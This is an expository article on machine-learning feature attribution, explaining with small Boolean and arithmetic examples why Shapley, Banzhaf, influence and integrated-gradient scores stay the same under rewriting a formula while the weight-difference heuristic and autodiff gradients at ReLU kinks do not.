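# Why some feature attributions survive rewriting a formula and others do not

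## What is the difference between explaining a function and explaining a formula?

Feature attribution methods explain what a formula or a trained model does by giving each input variable a number, its attribution, which measures how much the variable contributed to an output or to the function as a whole. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, the attributions might be −0.3 for the applicant's debts and +0.1 for income. The applicant would take these to mean that the debts counted against the loan and the income counted slightly in its favour. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe such a list as credit or blame shared out among the inputs. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing attributions, and two methods applied to the same prediction often disagree.

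A function assigns an output to every input. A formula is one way of writing a function, and every function can be written in many ways. Some attribution methods give the same scores whichever formula is used, while others can give different scores when the formula is rewritten, even if every output stays the same. This difference accounts for part of the disagreement between attribution methods, and very small formulas are enough to show it.

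### One prediction, or the whole function

Suppose a burglar alarm has two inputs, x and y. x is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut. y is 1 when somebody has switched the alarm off and 0 otherwise. The alarm sounds (output 1) when the door is open and nobody has switched it off, and stays silent (output 0) otherwise.

Suppose the alarm is sounding, so x = 1 and y = 0. To measure how much each input contributed, we need something to compare with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a baseline, the reference input against which a method explains a prediction. They do this because people who blame a cause are comparing it with its absence. For a network that recognises objects in pictures, they suggest an all-black picture as the baseline.

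The choice of baseline matters even for the alarm. If the baseline is a shut door and a working alarm (x = 0, y = 0), only the door differs from the actual case, so x gets a credit of 1 and y gets 0. If the baseline is a shut door and a switched-off alarm (x = 0, y = 1), both inputs differ, and neither change alone would have made the alarm sound. A method that splits joint credit evenly then gives each input 1/2. Sarpong and Commey compare a similar pair of cases for the product of two inputs and conclude that both answers are valid because they answer different comparison questions.

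These attributions are local, meaning they concern one prediction. A global attribution scores a variable for the function as a whole. One example is influence, the probability that flipping a variable changes the output when every combination of inputs is equally likely. Flipping x changes the alarm's output in two of the four cases, those where y = 0, and flipping y changes it in the two where x = 1, so each variable has influence 1/2.

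Averaging can turn a local score into a global one. *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) covers functions whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, like the alarm. It discusses "responsibility", which is calculated for one setting of the inputs, and "blame", which is the average responsibility over all settings. A refused applicant wants a local score, while an engineer deciding which inputs a model could do without wants a global one.

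### One function, many formulas

Nothing so far required a formula for the alarm; a description in words was enough. But the alarm has formulas, as many as anyone cares to write, and two of them will serve as the standing example from here on:

- Form A: x ∧ ¬y
- Form B: x − xy

Form A is a logical formula that reads "x and not y", where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Form B is an arithmetic formula that subtracts the product of x and y from x. A truth table shows whether the two forms agree by listing the output of each for every possible input.

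| x | y | xy | Form A: x ∧ ¬y | Form B: x − xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rows cover every possible input, and the last two columns match in each one. Forms A and B are therefore functionally equivalent, which means that they always give the same output for the same input. They match because, for values of 0 and 1, "not y" is 1 − y and "and" is multiplication, so form A is x(1 − y), which expands to form B.

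Under that definition, whether two formulas are the same function depends on which inputs are possible. The formula x − x²y also passes the four-row test, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. But if x could be 1/2, then at y = 1 this formula would give 1/4 while form B gives 0, so the two would be different functions. For the same reason, two models that agree on a set of test data need not be functionally equivalent. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports, from 93,510 comparisons, that models with matching predictions can receive quite different attributions, especially when they are of different types, such as a tree and a linear model. That finding does not show that the attribution methods depend on written form, because the models may differ on inputs outside the data. Many methods test such inputs when they mix values from the actual case with values from the baseline.

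A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or ¬y. A cube is an "and" of literals, worth 1 when all its literals are true and 0 otherwise. Form A is a single cube. A weighted sum of cubes adds up the weights of the cubes that are true. For example, 3(¬x) + 1(¬x ∧ y) is worth 4 when x is false and y is true. Form B is also a weighted sum, since xy is the cube x ∧ y. It gives the cube x the weight 1 and the cube x ∧ y the weight −1.

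Cubes also appear in real models. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) uses them to explain decision trees, models that send an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a "leaf" holding the output. In one of the paper's examples, a leaf with output 4 becomes the weighted cube 4(age ∧ ¬sugar), which is form A apart from the weight. The tree reaches that leaf only if it uses the person's own age and the baseline's value for sugar.

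One identity generates new forms without end. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, use the fact that any cube equals the sum of two longer cubes, one with an extra variable added and one with that variable's negation added. Applied to the cube x, with y as the extra variable, it gives

x = (x ∧ y) + (x ∧ ¬y).

Moving x ∧ y to the other side turns this into x − xy = x ∧ ¬y, which is again the equivalence of forms B and A. The right-hand side of the original identity contains y twice, but its value is always x, so changing y never changes it. Here y is a dummy variable, meaning that the function does not depend on it, whether or not it appears in the formula. A common requirement on attribution methods is that they give such a variable a score of zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) lists this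 requirement as the dummy axiom. In the alarm, however, y is not a dummy, because switching the alarm off silences it when the door is open.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that functionally equivalent networks must always receive identical attributions, a requirement they called implementation invariance. Under this requirement, if forms A and B describe the same alarm, they must receive the same explanation. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already put forward the ideal that attribution should depend on what a network does and not on how it was built. The 2017 paper made this an axiom, arguing that to attribute, in ordinary speech, is to assign credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and "such a definition does not refer to implementation details."

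The argument that equivalent formulas should get the same scores rests on what the word "attribution" means. It is persuasive to anyone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs, but less so to someone who wants to know how a particular model computed the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add a practical reason for the requirement, which is that without it, the scores may mix information about the model's architecture with information about its inputs.

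Invariance requires two implementations of the same function to receive the same scores under the same settings. The scores can still change when the settings change, as the alarm's local scores did when a new baseline moved them from 1 and 0 to 1/2 and 1/2. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adds a diagram of causes and effects among the inputs to the settings, states that the comparison is between two models under one shared explanation setup, and that changing the setup is meant to change the scores.

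### Two routes to a score

There are two ways to get from a formula to an attribution. A function-based method takes the route

formula → function → score.

When a method explains a function, its scores depend only on the input-output function and on stated settings such as the baseline. Forms A and B are the same function, so they must get the same scores for the same input and settings. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) makes this true by definition, because it defines an attribution method as a mapping that takes an input and a function and returns one score per feature.

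A structure-based method takes the route

formula → score.

When we explain a formula, the scores also depend on how the function is written or built. As a deliberately crude example, suppose we score each variable by the number of times it appears. Then x and y get one point each in Form A, but x gets two points and y gets one in Form B, so x looks twice as important as y even though both forms describe the same alarm. The same count would give y two points in (x ∧ y) + (x ∧ ¬y), where y is a dummy.

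A method explains the formula rather than the function if the attributions it produces depend on how the formula is written. Using the formula in the computation isn't enough, because nearly all methods do that, if only to run it.

The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes, passes this test even though it is usually computed layer by layer through a network. Form A is x(1 − y), where x and y can now be any real numbers. If we treat the intermediate result h = 1 − y as a hidden layer, the output is xh. This changes at rate x as h changes, and h changes at rate −1 as y changes, so the chain rule of calculus multiplies the two rates and gives −x. Form B, x − xy, has no intermediate result, and differentiating it with respect to y gives −x directly. Sundararajan and colleagues note that, in general, the chain rule guarantees the same gradient whether or not the calculation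 goes through intermediate results such as h.

Nadel and Wettenstein give a method for computing Shapley and Banzhaf values, two scores that average a variable's effect over combinations of the other variables. They prove that equivalent formulas get equal scores, even though the method uses only the cubes in a formula and their weights. A simpler method scores a variable x by subtracting the total weight of the cubes containing ¬x from the total weight of those containing x, and it can give equivalent formulas different scores.

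A recipe can also agree with a function-based score on some forms and differ from it on others. SAT solvers, programs that search for inputs making a logical formula true, have long used a rule called the two-sided Jeroslow-Wang value to decide which variable to try next. A variable's value is the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every group of literals in which it appears, negated or not, where n is the number of literals in the group. Harder and colleagues apply the rule to cubes joined by "or". Form A is one cube with two literals, so x and y each get 1/4. Doubling this gives 1/2, which equals the influence of each variable.

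Form A can be rewritten with a third variable z that makes no difference: (x ∧ ¬y ∧ z) or (x ∧ ¬y ∧ ¬z). Each of the two cubes has three literals, so x gets 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, as before, and so does y. But z also gets 1/4, although it is a dummy variable with influence 0. Harder and colleagues prove that doubling the rule's value gives a variable's influence if every two cubes contradict each other on some other variable. The two cubes here contradict each other only on z, so the theorem applies to x and y but not to z. The rule is therefore structure-based over all possible forms, even though doubling its value gives the exact influence whenever the formula meets the theorem's condition.

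The distinction matters for a trained model because nobody chose its written form. Swapping two of a neural network's internal units along with their connections changes its weights but not its outputs, as Zhao, Walters and Yu explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). Training can produce any of several equivalent sets of weights, depending on where it started. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues found that networks computing exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated internal representations. A score that depends on the written form may therefore partly reflect chance in how the network was trained.

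## Why do function-based values stay the same when the formula is rewritten?

Function-based scores survive rewriting because they depend only on the input-output function. Suppose a method computes its scores as T(f), where f is that function and T is a procedure that is fixed once the user has chosen the settings, such as the baseline. If two formulas both denote f, the method returns the same scores, T(f), for each.

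We can show that a method depends only on the function f by writing out its definition and finding every place where the model appears. This holds if the model appears only through its outputs, or through derivatives, which are limits of differences between outputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* contains a short example of this check. The general version of its formula has factors that the simplest version lacks, but those factors depend only on the diagram of causes and the mechanisms attached to it, not on the model, so the same invariance proof applies.

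### Scores built from outputs

Let a be the input to explain, b the baseline and n the number of variables. Leave-one-out sets one variable back to its baseline value and measures the change in the output:

leave-one-out(i) = f(a) − f(a with variable i set to its value in b)

The model appears twice, both times as an output.

The Shapley value measures the same kind of change from many starting points. Let v(S) be the output when the variables in a set S have their values from a and all the others have their values from b. If s is the number of variables in S, then

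Shapley(i) = sum over every S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

As Sarpong and Commey explain, the fraction is the probability that exactly the variables in S come before i in a random order of all n variables. The sum is therefore i's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the variables can be switched on. The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight instead:

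Banzhaf(i) = sum over every S without i of [1/2ⁿ⁻¹] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

In both formulas the weights come from counting variables, and the model appears only inside v, as an output. Influence needs no baseline, because it covers every setting of a Boolean function's inputs:

influence(i) = share of the 2ⁿ settings at which flipping i changes f

In the alarm example, each feature is either off (0) or on (1). The baseline (0, 0) is a shut door and a working alarm, and the input (1, 1) is an open door and an alarm that somebody has switched off. Form A, x ∧ ¬y, and form B, x − xy, both output 1 when only x is on and 0 in the other three cases. The rest of the calculation doesn't use either formula.

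If x comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and y then lowers it to 0 again, so x contributes 1 and y contributes −1. If y comes first, neither variable changes anything. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1/2 for x and −1/2 for y. They add up to zero because the alarm is silent at both ends of the comparison: the open door would have set it off, and the switch prevented that. (The earlier scores of 1 and 0 explained a different input, the sounding alarm at (1, 0).)

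The Banzhaf values are also 1/2 and −1/2, because with only two variables both methods give every set a weight of 1/2. If the alarm also needs power, p, the function becomes x ∧ ¬y ∧ p. The Shapley values are then 1/6 for x, 1/6 for p and −1/3 for y, while the Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. The two methods now give different scores, but each gives the same scores for every formula that denotes this function.

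Each variable in the two-variable alarm has influence 1/2, with no minus sign, because influence counts changes in either direction. For "x or y but not both", flipping x always changes the output, so x has influence 1. Switching x from false to true raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the Banzhaf value of x is 0.

The proof has a small gap, because a rewrite can add a variable. Rewriting the alarm with the dummy variable z, as (x ∧ ¬y ∧ z) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y ∧ ¬z), where ∨ means "or", raises n from 2 to 3 and changes all the weights. The scores of x and y stay the same, because z contributes nothing in any position, and deleting it from every order of the three variables gives each order of x and y equally often. Their Banzhaf values and influences also stay the same, because adding z doubles the number of cases without changing the proportions.

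Real models rarely have an obvious "off" value for each variable, so many Shapley methods use a background distribution. Sarpong and Commey describe a marginal and a conditional version. The marginal version draws the absent variables from the background data and averages the model's outputs. The conditional version averages the outputs over cases in which the present variables take their actual values. The two can give different scores when the variables are correlated, but both use only the model's outputs. The proof requires both formulas to use the same distribution. If a method took the distribution from the model's internals, rewriting the model could change the distribution.

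### Reading the Shapley value off a formula

Shapley values stay invariant even when computed from the terms of a formula. In form B, the term x gives 1 to x. The term xy gives 1/2 to each variable, since neither affects the term alone and the two are interchangeable. Form B subtracts xy from x, so x gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and y gets 0 − 1/2 = −1/2, as before.

This works because there is only one such expansion. Sarpong and Commey give the argument from Shapley's 1953 proof. The functions that are 1 when all the variables in some set are on, and 0 otherwise, form a basis. These functions are the cubes with no negated literals. Every function that is 0 when everything is off can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way, just as every point on a map has exactly one pair of coordinates. Multiplying out any other formula for the alarm therefore also gives x − xy.

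Shapley used the basis to prove that only one scoring method has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total change, interchangeable variables get equal scores, a variable that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sums of those games' scores. None of these properties concerns rewriting, because a game is a list of the values v(S) with no formula to rewrite. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about cost sharing in economics, where implementation invariance is implicit because the theory deals with cost functions directly.

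### Which scores are reasonable for a Boolean function?

Harder and colleagues also build invariance in from the start, by defining an importance value as a number that depends on a variable and a Boolean function. (The Jeroslow-Wang rule is not a candidate, because it needs a list of cubes.) They then set out the conditions that they think any reasonable importance value should meet:

- Every score lies between 0 and 1.
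- A dummy variable scores 0.
- If the function is simply x, or simply ¬x, then x is a "dictator" and scores 1.
- Renaming the variables, or replacing a variable with its negation, does not affect importance.
- Suppose two functions f and h contain the same component g, whose variables appear nowhere else, and raising g never lowers either function. If controlling g makes it at least as easy to turn f true as to turn h true, and at least as easy to turn f false, then g's variables score at least as high in f as in h.

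Only the last condition can rank variables with different roles. In (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅), for example, it implies that x₁ and x₂ must score at least as high as the other three, which each need two other variables, rather than one, to make the output true.

The Shapley values of the alarm fail these conditions because y gets −1/2. Harder and colleagues avoid this by changing the game. In one version, a set of variables is worth 1 if some setting of those variables makes the output 1 whatever the others are, and 0 otherwise. For the alarm, only x and y together are worth 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. This version also depends only on the outputs.

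Many values meet all five conditions, but influence is the only one that meets the dictator and dummy conditions above together with cofactor-additivity. Cofactor-additivity requires the score of x to be the average of its score with another variable z fixed at 0 and its score with z fixed at 1.

Applying the averaging rule to every variable except x leaves one function of x for each setting of the others. Each of these functions must be x, ¬x, constant 0 or constant 1. The dictator condition gives x a score of 1 in the first two cases, and the dummy condition gives it 0 in the other two. The score of x in the original function is the average of these scores, so it equals the share of settings at which changing x changes the output, which is the influence of x. In the alarm, fixing y at 0 leaves the function x, which scores 1, and fixing y at 1 leaves the constant 0, which scores 0, so x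 scores 1/2 overall.

The strength of this argument for influence depends on the averaging rule, which some sensible values don't obey. "Blame" is the average, over all settings, of how close a variable comes to being decisive. It meets the five general conditions but gives x a score of 5/8 in the alarm example. The extra 1/8 comes from the case where the door is shut and the alarm is switched off. Opening the door would change nothing there unless somebody first switched the alarm back on, and under blame a variable one step away from being decisive gets half credit.

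### Integrated gradients

When inputs can take any real value, a variable can change gradually instead of only switching on. Its derivative gives its effect at a given point, but a single derivative estimates the effect of a large change poorly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending on a foreign good is amount × price × exchange rate. If the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the end point assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, which add up to 130.5 rather than 86.

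Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG(i) = (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(a − b)) dt

The scores then add up to f(a) − f(b), a property called completeness. They depend on the model only through the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. Two functions that agree everywhere have the same derivatives wherever these exist, so they get the same scores.

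To apply this to the alarm, let x and y take any value from 0 to 1. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal t. Both forms give the same derivatives. The derivative with respect to x is 1 − y, which averages 1/2 along the line, and the derivative with respect to y is −x, which averages −1/2.

| Method | Score of x | Score of y | How the model enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −1 | outputs with and without one change |
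| Shapley value | 1/2 | −1/2 | outputs for every set of variables |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | −1/2 | outputs for every set of variables |
| Influence | 1/2 | 1/2 | outputs at every setting |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | −1/2 | derivatives along a line |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree here because both satisfy the same five axioms. Sun and Sundararajan prove that these axioms allow only one answer when no term contains a variable multiplied by itself.

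The formula x − x²y has the same truth table as forms A and B, but it contains a squared variable. Its Shapley values are still 1/2 and −1/2, since they depend only on the four corner outputs. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 and −1/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, with a baseline of zero, the method divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so x gets two thirds of the credit for x²y and y gets one third. This does not violate invariance, because x − x²y and x − xy are different functions once x can take values such as 1/2. Anyone who rewrites a Boolean formula before applying integrated gradients therefore has to check that the two versions also agree between 0 and 1.

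To guarantee the same integrated gradients, two formulas must agree near the line from the baseline to the input as well as on it. For example, the functions f(x, y) = x and g(x, y) = y have equal outputs everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but integrated gradients gives all the credit to x for f and to y for g.

### The claim that only path methods will do

Path methods can follow routes other than a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each step of the route, they multiply the function's derivative with respect to each variable by the change in that variable, then add up each variable's results over the whole route. All path methods satisfy implementation invariance for the same reason integrated gradients does.

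Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed the converse, that only path methods satisfy all four of implementation invariance, completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity. Linearity requires the scores of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of the models' scores. They relied on Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project. Sun and Sundararajan had been more careful in 2011, writing only that they suspected a version of the theorem held for attribution.

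The claim is false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, traced the problem to two assumptions that make sense for costs but not for neural networks. Friedman's theorem assumes that greater demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. When negative attributions are allowed, the four axioms also permit routes that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

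For the function xy, one such route starts at (0, 0), goes once round the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The variable x increases only when y is 0, which leaves xy unchanged, and decreases when y is 1, which lowers xy by 1. Its score is therefore −1, while y scores 2. This method satisfies all four axioms, and the scores add up to 1, as required. But xy never falls when x or y rises, so no average of forward-only routes could give either variable a negative score.

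To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no variable get a negative score if the function never decreases along any forward-only path from the baseline to the input. At least for functions with continuous derivatives, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the weighted averages of forward-only path methods. They omit implementation invariance because they already define an attribution method as taking a function as its input. They leave open whether the original axioms allow anything besides averages of path methods, even when the paths can double back.

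The second half of the 2017 argument also needed correcting. Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric variables equally, but in 2021 Lerma and Lucas found others. These follow the straight line whenever the symmetry condition applies and bend away from it when it does not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness among forward-only path methods by also requiring that the scores stay the same when the units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

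Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by an AI safety organisation, still relies on the original claim to recommend integrated gradients for measuring how strongly features inside a network interact. The corrections concern whether other methods satisfy the same axioms, so they do not weaken the case for calling path methods invariant.

### Kinks

The argument for integrated gradients has an exception where the derivative does not exist. Many networks use ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at zero. According to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021), the value used for the derivative there could be anything from 0 to 1. The popular software packages TensorFlow and PyTorch use 0, as *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*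 (2020) reports.

This convention can produce the wrong derivative even for a function with no kink. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. These packages use automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each step of the program. At x = 0 both ReLU terms contribute 0, so it returns 0. A different convention would not solve the problem. If the software set ReLU's derivative at 0 to s, it would return 2s, which is correct only when s is 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and for that formula the software would return s² + s, which is 3/4 when s is 1/2.

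Software can also overestimate a slope. *λ_S* (2020) points out that max(x, 0) + min(0, x) equals x, which has slope 1, but PyTorch gave its slope at zero as 2. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, wrote ReLU in three equivalent ways and got slopes at zero of 0, 1 and 1/2 from TensorFlow. They explain that automatic differentiation "acts on programs not on functions", and they prove that no nontrivial operation on functions alone can account for everything the software returns. The software's gradient at a kink is therefore a structure-based score, although the mathematical gradient is function-based wherever it exists.

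The gradient that software returns at a kink usually does not affect integrated gradients. If the line crosses the kink at a single point, that point has zero length and so contributes nothing to the integral.

The trouble comes when the line runs along the kink. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of such points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this example to show that integrated gradients can fail to exist. A program will still return an answer, and with TensorFlow's and PyTorch's convention the answer depends on how somebody wrote the maximum:

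| Program for max(x₁, x₂) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2) + ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In every row the scores add up to 1, the correct total. Bolte and Pauwels prove that this always happens, because along any straight segment the derivatives the software returns integrate to the true change in output, even on a kink. Checking that the scores add up, a common test of an implementation, therefore does not reveal the problem.

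*On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) demonstrates the underlying fault in PyTorch. It describes two programs for the maximum of four numbers, built from different versions of ReLU, and subtracts one from the other. The result is 0 for every input, yet PyTorch returns a nonzero derivative for some inputs. Such ties are not necessarily rare in practice. For example, if a network takes the maximum of two equally bright neighbouring pixels and the baseline is an all-black picture, the pixels stay tied along the whole line.

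Rounding off the kinks does not make the scores the same for every version of the formula. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that can approximate it as closely as desired, and prove that the scores of the smoothed network approach those of the original if almost none of the line's length lies on kinks. That condition fails here. With softplus, all three programs in the table give 1/2 and 1/2. But x₂ + ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) is also the maximum, since applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once, and smoothing that version gives 1/3 and 2/3 however close the approximation. The Shapley value uses only the outputs at the four corners, which are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so it gives each variable 1/2 in every version.

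## Why does the weight-difference heuristic give different answers for equivalent formulas?

The weight-difference heuristic is about the simplest score that anyone could read off a weighted sum of cubes:

weight difference(i) = (total weight of cubes containing i) − (total weight of cubes containing ¬i)

The weight-difference heuristic gives different answers for equivalent formulas because it counts every cube in full, however rarely the cube is true. A rewrite can replace one cube with several that are each true less often, and the heuristic then counts the same contribution several times.

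Nadel and Wettenstein define this rule in an appendix as the "simple weight difference" of positive and negated literals. They use it as an example of a rule that is not "robust", and do not recommend it. They call a rule robust if it gives equivalent formulas the same scores.

The heuristic is right when every cube consists of a single literal. In 2a + 1.5b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, it gives a a score of 2 and b a score of 1.5. These are also the Shapley and Banzhaf values, because switching on a always adds 2 and switching on b always adds 1.5. The heuristic also handles negation correctly. In 3(¬x), switching x on lowers the output by 3, and x gets −3.

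### Three ways to go wrong

The heuristic can give different scores for equivalent formulas when they contain longer cubes. In form A of the alarm, x ∧ ¬y, the only cube has weight 1, so the door x gets 1 and the off switch y gets −1. In form B, x − xy, the cubes x and xy have weights 1 and −1, so the door gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the switch gets −1. Someone who read only the second pair of scores would wrongly conclude that the door doesn't affect the alarm.

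A dummy variable can also pick up a score. Take the function that is simply x, and split it on y, then split one of the two resulting cubes on z:

x = (x ∧ y) + (x ∧ ¬y ∧ z) + (x ∧ ¬y ∧ ¬z)

Exactly one of the three cubes is true whenever x is true, so the function has not changed. But the scores of x, y and z have changed from 1, 0 and 0 to 3, −1 and 0. y gets −1 because it appears once unnegated and twice negated. This score wrongly suggests that switching y on can lower the output.

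The third failure is harder to notice, because the scores look reasonable. In 2a + 1.5b, a ranks above b. Splitting b on a new variable c gives

2a + 1.5(b ∧ c) + 1.5(b ∧ ¬c)

and b now gets 3, which puts it above a. The dummy c gets 0, as it should, so nothing in the list of scores hints that something is wrong.

Nadel and Wettenstein's appendix contains a larger pair of equal formulas:

- 3(¬x₁) + 5(x₁ ∧ ¬x₃) + 2(¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃)
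- 5(x₁) − 5(x₃) + 3(¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₃) + 10(¬x₁ ∧ x₃) − 2(¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃)

When x₁ is on, both formulas equal 5 if x₃ is off and 0 if x₃ is on. When x₁ is off, they equal 5 if x₂ and x₃ are both on and 3 otherwise. The heuristic gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ the scores 0, 2 and −3 on the first formula, and −6, 2 and 0 on the second. So x₃ looks most important and x₁ looks irrelevant on the first formula, and their roles are reversed on the second. The Banzhaf values are −1, 1/2 and −2 for both formulas.

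Rewriting a formula can change its scores by any amount. The sum w(x ∧ y) + w(x ∧ ¬y) − w(x) is 0 for every setting of x and y, so adding it to a formula changes no output. But it raises the score of x by w and leaves the score of y unchanged. For example, adding 101(x ∧ y) + 101(¬x ∧ y) − 101(y) to form A changes the score of y from −1 to 100, while x keeps its score of 1. With two or more variables, any function can be written to produce any list of scores. Unless the form of the formula is restricted, the scores therefore carry no information about the function.

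Banning this sort of padding would not be enough to make the heuristic give the same answer for equivalent formulas. In the rewriting of x above, every weight is positive and no two cubes are ever true together, yet the heuristic still assigns −1 to y.

### Dividing by the length of the cube

All these failures come from the identity that splits one cube into two. Suppose a cube of weight w contains x. After a split on z, there are two cubes of weight w that contain x, so the contribution to the score of x doubles. But each new cube is true only half as often as the old one. The remedy is to halve a cube's weight for every literal after the first:

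score(i) = sum over the cubes containing i or ¬i of ± weight / 2^(length − 1)

The sign is plus if the cube contains i and minus if it contains ¬i. A cube with k literals now contributes w/2ᵏ⁻¹ to x. After a split, each of the two longer cubes contributes w/2ᵏ, so the total is still w/2ᵏ⁻¹. The new variable z gets w/2ᵏ from one cube and −w/2ᵏ from the other, which sum to zero.

| Formula | Undivided scores | Divided scores |
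|---|---|---|
| x ∧ ¬y | x = 1, y = −1 | x = 1/2, y = −1/2 |
| x − xy | x = 0, y = −1 | x = 1/2, y = −1/2 |
| x | x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 | x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 |
| (x ∧ y) + (x ∧ ¬y ∧ z) + (x ∧ ¬y ∧ ¬z) | x = 3, y = −1, z = 0 | x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 |
| 2a + 1.5b | a = 2, b = 1.5, c = 0 | a = 2, b = 1.5, c = 0 |
| 2a + 1.5(b ∧ c) + 1.5(b ∧ ¬c) | a = 2, b = 3, c = 0 | a = 2, b = 1.5, c = 0 |

The divided scores are the Banzhaf values. Nadel and Wettenstein prove this using additivity. The Banzhaf value of a sum is the sum of the Banzhaf values, so it is enough to check an arbitrary cube with weight w and k literals.

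- If the cube does not contain i at all, switching i on never changes it, so i gets 0.
- If it contains i unnegated, the cube is worth 0 while i is off. With i on, it is worth w when the other k − 1 literals are all true, which happens in 1 out of every 2ᵏ⁻¹ settings of the other variables. The average change is w/2ᵏ⁻¹.
- If it contains ¬i, the cube is worth 0 while i is on, and the same count gives −w/2ᵏ⁻¹.

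Adding up the cubes gives the formula. Since the Banzhaf value depends only on the function's outputs, equivalent formulas must get the same divided scores. Nadel and Wettenstein remark that the proof is straightforward but the result is not obvious, because the calculation uses only the list of cubes and never evaluates the function.

Before calculating anything, Nadel and Wettenstein delete every cube that contains both a variable and its negation, because such a cube is never true. If they kept these cubes, adding 8(x ∧ ¬x ∧ y) to a formula would raise the score of y by 8/4 = 2 without changing any output.

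A second proof doesn't use Banzhaf values and also works as a test for other rules. If we keep splitting a formula's cubes until each one contains every variable, each cube is true at exactly one setting. After we add duplicates together, each cube's weight is the function's output at that setting, so two equivalent formulas give the same list of cubes. If a score adds up over cubes and no single split changes it, the two original formulas must therefore have the same score.

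The split test is needed because additivity over cubes is a weak condition. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) defines it as the requirement that a formula's score equal the weighted sum of its cubes' scores, and presents an algorithm that can compute any such score for a decision tree. The weight-difference heuristic meets this condition because it scores each cube separately and adds the results, so an analyst could use it in the algorithm and get numbers with no error message.

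The test also explains why the divisor has to be 2. If each extra literal divided the weight by 3, splitting a cube that contributes 1 to x's importance would reduce that contribution to 2/3.

### The Shapley version

The Shapley value passes the split test in another way. Its divisor depends on how many of the literals are negated, as well as on the length. For a cube with weight w, p unnegated variables and q negated ones, Nadel and Wettenstein's formula amounts to

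- w × (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)! for each unnegated variable
- −w × p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)! for each negated variable

These fractions come from counting the orders in which the variables can be switched on one by one, starting with all of them off. An unnegated variable i makes the cube true only if the other p − 1 unnegated variables are already on and all q negated ones are still off. The variables before i can come in (p − 1)! orders and those after it in q! orders, so this happens in (p − 1)! q! of the (p + q)! possible orders. A negated variable makes the cube false only if all p unnegated variables come before it and the other q − 1 negated ones come after it.

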